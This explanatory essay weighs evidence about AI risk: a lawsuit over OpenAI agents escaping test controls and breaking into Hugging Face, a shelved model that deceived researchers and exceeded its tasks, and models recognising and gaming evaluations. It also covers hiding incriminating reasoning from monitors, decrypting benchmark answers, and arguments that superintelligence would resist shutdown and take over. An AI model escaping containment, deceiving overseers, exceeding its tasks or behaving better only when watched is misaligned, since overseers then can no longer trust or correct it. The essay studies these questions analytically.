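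California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with safeguards deliberately removed, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

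The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief". OpenAI has conceded some of the underlying facts, including that its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, but it disputes what those facts imply. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

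That reply doesn't settle the matter. If every lab has the problem, such models may be hard to contain, or every lab may be under the same pressure to hurry. Anthropic's break-ins, which followed a configuration mistake, fit both explanations. We can't tell which is right by comparing the two companies, because they are competing with each other. A useful comparison would need a developer with equally capable models and no rivals, and there isn't one.

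The case is also an awkward example of competition shortening tests, since the harm happened during a test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested carelessly. Even a proven preference for growth would not show that pressure from a rival caused the carelessness. Showing that would require evidence such as a message in which a manager refuses to fix the test environment because another company is about to release a model.

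The suit could change the incentive as well as provide evidence about it, but probably not through the fines. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI has much more to lose from the demands that it change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

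### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected it to be much better at working without human help.

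This decision counts against the claim that competition always overrides safety tests. It also looks like a change since April 2025, when OpenAI released an update despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI afterwards promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measurements looked good, and it seems to have done so in this case.

The decision is weaker evidence that commercial pressure has little effect. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The Hugging Face break-in had also happened two months earlier, and Bonta announced his investigation that September. A model that deceives people could have brought more lawsuits and driven away business customers. OpenAI may have put safety ahead of profit, or the safer choice may also have been the more profitable one. A stronger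 test would be a company holding back its only competitive model while a rival took its customers.

### What companies let others see

Commercial incentives also affect how much evidence companies make public. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. On those figures, about two-thirds were not public. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports.

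AI developers seem to be disclosing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal, including about training data and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition revised some questions and added new companies.

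Sometimes a company has a good reason for secrecy that also suits its business. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based partly on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Someone who sincerely fears a race to build powerful AI could want to keep such information private, but so could someone who wants to win it. METR saw the redacted evidence, so its conclusions don't depend on what Anthropic chose to publish, but its readers can't check them.

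Companies have more reason to publish good news than bad, so a developer's silence should make outsiders more suspicious, but only slightly, because a careful company also has security and privacy reasons to withhold information. A developer can also keep its records private while calling for more evidence before governments regulate. Settlements can keep private the documents that a trial would have made public. Plaintiffs select evidence too, and a state attorney general gains politically from a dramatic case.

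### Ratings for incentive-driven harm

| Case | The incentive led to the behaviour | The behaviour caused serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbots | Medium evidence, low agreement | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| Apps designed to hold attention | Medium evidence, medium agreement | Medium evidence, low agreement |
| Neglected safety in testing | Limited evidence, low agreement | Medium evidence, medium agreement |

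Chatbots clearly flatter people, but there is little agreement on the cause. OpenAI partly blamed user ratings, while Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The evidence that flattery has led to deaths consists mainly of individual cases that are still disputed, and the available experiments did not study people in crisis.

The social media case has the best evidence of motive, because internal documents held up under cross-examination before a jury. The harm rating is no higher than medium because the verdict concerns only one woman, and the companies still deny that scientists have shown social media to cause mental illness.

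For neglected safety, the second rating is higher than the first because the break-in is well established and OpenAI has accepted that its controls failed. The available evidence doesn't explain why the controls were weak. If California obtains OpenAI's internal messages from the weeks before the attack, they could raise the first rating or show that the cause was an ordinary mistake.

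## What the record so far can say about harms not yet seen

Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth hard enough to threaten civilisation, even though nobody has ever seen such an impact. They start from thousands of recorded small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose (the figures are invented) that impacts of a certain energy came once a year, those ten times as powerful once a decade, and those a hundred times as powerful once a century. If the pattern continued, an impact a thousand times as powerful would come about once in a thousand years, even if nobody had recorded one.

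Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and make agriculture collapse worldwide. The risk is how often impacts of at least that size occur.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider it an exception that works only because an asteroid impact is purely physical, and large rocks obey the same laws as small ones. A reader's comment under the essay adds that the asteroid estimate has a clear baseline, which is what would happen if nobody intervened. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human work, and companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them.

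### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Car insurers, for example, use past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing the class always takes some judgement. In car insurance, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class would have given a different probability.

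Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is even harder to forecast. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the two main unknowns: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They also see no theory that could replace past cases, as physics does for asteroids.

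The law professor Matthew Tokson replied that an event without precedent can have parts that do have precedents. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, divides the extinction scenario into three parts and proposes multiplying their probabilities:

| Part of the scenario | Precedents | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI more capable than people | Superhuman play at chess and Go, high exam scores, earlier breakthroughs, rapid growth in ability | Whether and when separate skills add up to general superiority |
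| The AI pursues goals that people don't want | Misbehaving AI systems, and employees and companies that act against the interests they should serve | Whether developers would notice and correct this in a much more capable system |
| People die out as a result | Species that humans or invasive animals drove to extinction | Whether an AI that people built would displace them in the same way |

The reply works best for the first part. Capabilities have a long record, and some old disputes about how people would use AI are over. Developers have built AI agents, connected them to the internet and let them run without supervision. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, recalls in *Science and speculation* (2026) that people used to argue about whether anyone would do these things.

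Past cases are a partial guide to misalignment. Tokson's examples in 2024 included a system that "sorted" data by deleting it and another that pretended to be inactive when researchers were watching. The break-ins of 2026 are much stronger precedents, and they make it hard to argue that we can learn nothing about losing control from past cases. But in those cases people found out, shut the agents down and changed their procedures, so they are not precedents for misalignment that nobody can correct.

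The third part gains the least support from the record. Tokson notes that humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Yet most species still exist, while many large flightless birds died out soon after people reached their islands, so the answer depends on which species are used for comparison. The comparison with AI is also limited because none of those species built humans, tested them or kept a way to switch them off.

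Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts carries the uncertainty of the third into the result. Suppose someone gives the first part 80%, the second between 10% and 50% if the first happens, and the third between 1% and 50% if the first two happen. The product is then anywhere from 0.08% to 20%, a 250-fold range. Most of that range comes from the third part, which has the poorest precedents. This is a reason to distrust any single figure, including a reassuringly low one.

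### How far an incident should move a belief

New evidence can make a claim more or less probable even without a reference class, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. Cotra describes science at its best as a way of finding facts with likelihood ratios so large that people agree whatever they believed before. A single AI incident rarely provides evidence that strong.

Take the claim that a misaligned AI system will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. One person gives it 5% and another 50%. Then a group of agents breaks into a real company. Suppose both people think that, if the claim is true, an incident this serious had a 90% chance of happening by now. The size of the update then depends on how probable they thought such an incident was if the claim is false:

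| Chance of the incident if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | From 5% to | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | 5.9% | 54.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 13.6% | 75% |
| 10% | 9 | 32% | 90% |

The figures are invented, but people do differ in this way. The top row describes someone who always expected companies to have embarrassing accidents and then fix the cause, and the bottom row describes someone who thought models misbehave only when researchers set them up to. Two sceptics who both start at 5% can rightly end up at 6% and 32% because they made different predictions.

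In the middle row, both people multiply their odds by three, yet the gap between their probabilities grows from 45 percentage points to 61. Two people can see the same evidence and agree on its strength without their stated probabilities moving closer together.

The details of an incident can also weaken the case for catastrophe. In the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have wanted to learn how their test would be scored. Someone who expects catastrophe because AI systems will seek power might have put the chance of that motive, given a break-in, at only 30%. Someone who sees misbehaviour as a correctable side effect of training might have put it at 60%. The ratio for that detail is 0.5, and multiplying it by the ratio of 3 from the middle row gives 1.5. The person at 5% would then move to about 7%, and the person at 50% to 60%.

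People can easily adjust these numbers after the event, since a worried person can remember predicting exactly this and a sceptic can remember expecting accidents all along. The exercise is much more convincing if they write their predictions down beforehand. A second break-in with the same cause should change their estimates less than the first, because by then both would expect it.

Raising a belief from 5% to 95% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361, compared with 19 for someone who starts at 50%. One break-in is unlikely to provide a ratio close to 361, because careless testing could cause a break-in even in a world where no catastrophe follows.

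### What a clean record can show

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the absence of disasters so far. Medicine has a standard calculation for what to infer when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, and it also applies to AI tests.

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every run, and one run doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

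(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the approximation is suitable for samples larger than 30. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

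The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.012% per run after 25,000 runs without a failure. If people use the system ten million times a day, that bound allows up to 1,200 failures a day. The bound is not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug regulators' use of the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are. But ruling out more than one failure a day at that level of use would take 30 million runs without a failure.

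A fairly large test can easily miss a problem as rare as Anthropic's break-ins, which occurred in about one run in 23,500. If runs failed independently at that rate, a test of 25,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of finding no break-ins.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study reports zero harms, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied for how long. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, for example, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, and a record of no observed failures is compatible with as many as 2,400 failures a day.

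### What breaks the rule for AI

The rule applies to the system that was tested, and AI developers keep replacing their systems. *Missing data as data* points out that finding no burglaries in reports from 99% of a population is better evidence of their absence than finding none in reports from 10%. By that standard, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is good evidence about the period it covers, but even a complete search of past transcripts would not cover next year's model.

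A new model can also make old detection methods less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using over 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, better-hidden misbehaviour or both. Most of the evidence for hiding comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so better behaviour may well be the main explanation. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

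Another difficulty is that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in a mixture of 746 transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

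A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning that they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes a model that did act on what it recognised. In some runs of a web-search test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted its answers.

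The newest evidence is more worrying, though thin. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task where they could cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Four days earlier, peralice had written about models' failure to adjust their behaviour in this way.

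Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

If peralice's result holds more widely, a developer whose tests the model recognises could measure a cheating rate of 7% when the rate elsewhere is 34%. More runs wouldn't help, because even a million clean runs of a recognisable test would tightly bound only the failure rate in recognisable tests, not the rate in ordinary work.

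The rule also fails when a model has behaved well only because it lacked the ability to do otherwise. Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If an older model couldn't do this, the fact that it never did so on its own initiative is no evidence about its inclinations.

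The absence of a global catastrophe caused by AI so far is weak evidence about whether much more capable systems will be dangerous. If no system yet has been able to cause one, we would almost certainly have seen none whether or not later systems will be dangerous. The absence does count against predictions that systems at today's level would already have caused one.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in a booster rocket had let hot gas leak through.

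Before the Challenger accident in 1986, space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12%, or one flight in eight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the risk at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. It would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

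The record wasn't clean, either. Hot gas had damaged the rings on several earlier flights, but managers had come to accept this because the crews returned safely. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. The commission later noted that temperature seemed to make no difference when only the flights with damage were compared, but a pattern appeared when it added the flights without damage. All four flights with the joint at 17°C or below had damage, but only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above did.

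Challenger launched in air of about 2°C, roughly 8°C colder than at any previous launch. The 24 earlier safe returns were therefore indirect evidence about the risk that morning, and the damaged O-rings from earlier flights were a warning that the risk increased in colder air. An AI developer would repeat NASA's two mistakes if it counted small breaches of a rule as successes because they caused no harm, and then relied on that record for a more capable model.

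### How evidence goes out of date

The best-known example of AI evidence going stale concerns productivity rather than harm. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

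The trial was good, and its result is a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. But it tested tools available from February to June 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same work.

METR began repeating the trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the method failed. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

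| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Repeat, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Repeat, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The repeat study probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR (2026) calls its figures an unreliable signal and thinks the real benefit was likely larger. By July 2026, METR researcher Kwa was arguing for a much bigger effect. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there. The calculation assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The two results also concern different kinds of workers, so they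 can't be read as a trend.

Results from an AI trial go out of date faster than results from a drug trial, because the drug stays the same, while most people may have stopped using the AI product by the time the results appear. When one AI trial was repeated, the comparison group also shrank because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Studies of how much AI helps criminals or novice biologists could have the same problem, since they too need people who will do without it.

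Cotra uses the METR trials to argue that AI is changing faster than researchers can build a well-grounded picture of it. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. Cotra doubts that the evidence on AI will ever be as solid as the evidence on climate change, but thinks researchers might still agree enough, soon enough, to justify serious technical standards, partly because AI's rapid progress gives them so much to test.

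### Imagining disasters before giving them a probability

All the methods so far start from things that have happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Their proposal is a procedure for moving events from the last group into the second:

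1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how probable the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. An agency combines these estimates with those for events that have really happened, publishes the result and commissions another story.

The model for this is a US Treasury exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can work out which of its customers are in the affected area.

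Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, which makes the expected loss $500 million a year. If analysts who don't write scenarios have only a 20% chance of thinking of this catastrophe, they will on average leave out $400 million of that yearly loss, which writing scenarios can help them include.

That calculation depends on the 1 in 1,000, which is the weakest part of the proposal. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise mainly estimate how much a bomb would cost, not how likely it is. For an AI catastrophe, the underwriters would have to supply the probability without a reference class, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor identified. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on an event that hasn't happened. In their mathematics, the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, but underwriters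 who share the same fears could all err in the same direction.

They do consider what happens if people become too frightened. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should help, because the underwriters can give a lurid story a very low probability. In the model, though, this works only if the underwriters become suitably sceptical as the imagined disaster gets larger, and their ability to do so is an assumption of the model.

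People writing the scenarios may also favour dramatic events or those that resemble familiar ones. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but one successful attack can inspire others, and a failed power grid can bring down the banks. Publishing a scenario could give criminals ideas. A misaligned AI system might also learn which actions people are watching for and choose one that nobody has described. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce that danger, but outsiders could no longer check the estimates.

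The scenarios could be useful even if nobody trusts the probabilities. When a scenario sets out each step towards a catastrophe, people know what to look for along the way, such as agents that copy themselves to outside computers or tamper with the records of their actions. If sceptics and worriers both write down how likely they think each step is, they will have agreed in advance on how much seeing it should change their minds.

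## Arguments that catastrophe is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied AI risk for more than two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if any group builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They do not base this prediction on the record of incidents. They mean it literally and regard it as close to certain, though they don't claim to know when anyone will build such a system or exactly how it would kill people.

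### How the argument works

The argument starts from how developers make AI systems. As Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), engineers build a language model by setting up billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the model does well in training. They don't write its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the finished numbers and work out what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

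They conclude that training can't give developers precise control over a system's goals, because it rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online supplement about an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI may have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, and the difference would matter only once the AI could get what it likes in some other way. Their main precedent is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which people now satisfy with ice cream.

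Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that most goals leave no place for humans. MIRI's *The Problem* compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. For a system that pursues any goal this persistently, being switched off or having its goal changed is an obstacle. More energy and materials would help with almost any goal. People use both and could build a rival superintelligence, so they could also be obstacles, even to a system with no hostility toward them. If the system built factories fast enough, their waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable.

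Finally, they argue that a superintelligence would win. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. In a week they would do nearly 200 years' worth of thinking. Their experiments would not speed up as much, but they could plan each one carefully, as engineers plan a space probe.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that catastrophe is so hard to prevent because people get only one attempt. Developers can find and correct mistakes while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, the first serious mistake is final. All the tests have to take place before that point, when a system that would seize power if it could has every reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests does little to reassure them.

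### Predicting an end point without the path

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims certainty about the outcome while admitting that it can't describe the steps. It defends this by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones, in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. Similarly, nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but your ticket will almost certainly lose.

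It is easy to predict that the ice cube will melt because almost every possible arrangement of its molecules is a melted one, and nothing in the glass steers them towards the rare exceptions. In an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a prediction that works for a different reason. When a friend drives you to the airport in a strange city, you can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will reach the airport, because the driver is steering towards it.

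The case for extinction uses both kinds of reasoning. The claim that a superintelligence would win is like the drive to the airport, because you can predict that Stockfish will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. The claim about its goals is more like the lottery, and MIRI compares the possible outcomes to tickets, most of which lose.

The lottery comparison is the weaker of these, because training doesn't draw goals at random. Developers steer a model towards being helpful and harmless, so extinction is an easy call only if that steering almost completely fails. The barn example shows that developers can't be sure of instilling the goal they want, but not that they will almost certainly miss it by enough to kill everyone.

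A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay disputing the book's confidence, defends the book by asking for the last digit of the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. The digit must be 0 because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who hasn't noticed this might think every digit is equally likely. The commenter is right that a question can seem open only because you haven't seen the argument that settles it. But anyone can check the argument about the zero in a few seconds, while people who have studied the argument about superintelligence for years still disagree about it.

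### If it is built

The book's title makes a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. It leaves open whether anyone will. Harms stresses that the authors call this claim easy but do not say the same about whether humanity will build such a system soon. MIRI's main hope is a worldwide ban, which would give researchers time to find better methods.

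The two claims can have very different probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence, and a 95% chance of extinction if they do, should put extinction by this route at 57%. To be 95% sure of extinction overall, someone who is 99% sure of the conditional claim must also be 96% sure that a superintelligence will be built.

Published figures often mix up conditional and overall probabilities. MIRI gives its research leaders' estimate as "upward of 90%", conditional on governments not responding aggressively and soon. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, which allows almost no chance of a successful ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* guesses that MIRI's probability is around 95% to 99%, without stating a condition. When the interviewer Liron Shapira asked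 MIRI's Harlan Stewart for a probability of doom, Stewart first asked whether the question was about the overall risk or about a superintelligence built with current methods.

### Yampolskiy's 99.99%

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%. He thinks permanently controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, whereas MIRI thinks people might learn to align one after generations of research.

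Yampolskiy sets out the reasons in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. People can't fully predict a system smarter than they are, since anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would play equally well. They also can't fully verify it, because the verifier would itself need checking. He compares a guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work for every action of every system for ever.

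These arguments may well show that nobody can guarantee control of AI, but the risk could still be small. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, yet very few airliners crash. Justifying a 99.99% probability of catastrophe also requires a reason to think that failure is likely.

Small risks can add up to a large one over time. A constant risk of 1% a year would produce a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. But reaching 99.99% in a century would take a risk of about 9% every year, with no improvement as people learn from experience. An argument that perfect control is impossible doesn't provide a yearly figure, so we can't use it to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 99.99% or 1%.

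### Multiplying the steps

A case with several steps is only as probable as all of them together. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out the usual argument premise by premise in order to look for holes. A version with five steps might go like this:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its training gives it goals that nobody intended.
3. People fail to notice and correct this in time.
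4. Its goals lead it to get rid of humans.
5. It succeeds.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the five probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Even strong confidence in every step leaves considerable doubt about the conclusion:

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
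| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |
| 99.998% | 99.99% |

Multiplying probabilities can also make catastrophe look too unlikely. Harms was replying to a philosophy blogger who listed five ways humanity might escape it and gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy" and, as Harms reports, identifies three errors in it. People don't adjust their later estimates enough when they assume that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also tend to give every step a middling probability, so a long enough list of steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

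In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the first three stages has probably shown the strengths that will get him through the rest, so Trump's chances in the later stages should have been well above 50%.

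The blogger's calculation has a similar weakness. Two of the five escapes were that ordinary training would produce a safe system and that researchers would invent better methods if it didn't. Harms objects that some reasons for optimism about better methods, such as training a model in many environments, had already counted in favour of ordinary training. If the blogger had treated alignment as a single question and given it a 70% chance of success, the result would have been 8.6% instead of 2.6%.

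Splitting a forecast into parts can also inflate a danger. Harms imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Those figures imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century, though the person has no real evidence about a year such as 2093. The argument from a constant yearly risk uses the same calculation, so Yampolskiy's supporters need evidence for the yearly figure before they can rely on it.

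The reply about other routes is somewhat persuasive. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it never escaped human control, because it would make powerful weapons easier to create. Harms adds that companies and governments might gradually hand over power to AI to keep up with their rivals. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe with a 40% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 78%. But several independent safeguards would reduce the danger by the same arithmetic, so counting only the routes to catastrophe doesn't show how likely it is.

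The multiple stage fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust a low number that comes only from multiplying, but it doesn't show that the high number is right. For the conclusion to be nearly certain, every step on at least one route has to be nearly certain given the ones before. Near certainty may be reasonable for the last step, since a system far more capable than humanity in every respect would probably win a conflict with us. It is much harder to defend for the step about goals, because we can't infer a system's goals from its capability alone.

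### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument itself contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability also has to include what would happen if it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

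Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for risks that experts consider tiny, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They note that doubt about an argument also lowers a very high estimate.

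Take someone who finds the case for extinction persuasive. They think that extinction is 99% likely if the argument is sound, that there is an 80% chance it is sound, and that extinction is 10% likely otherwise. The formula gives 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is about 81%. Other starting points give different results:

| Extinction if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Extinction otherwise | Result |
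|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 10% | 81% |
| 99% | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 50% | 10% | 55% |

Estimating how often arguments are flawed is hard, but Ord and colleagues cite some evidence from science. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all got the scrutiny that top journals get. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Arguments about machines that don't exist yet are presumably more likely to be flawed than these papers, which reported on things people had measured.

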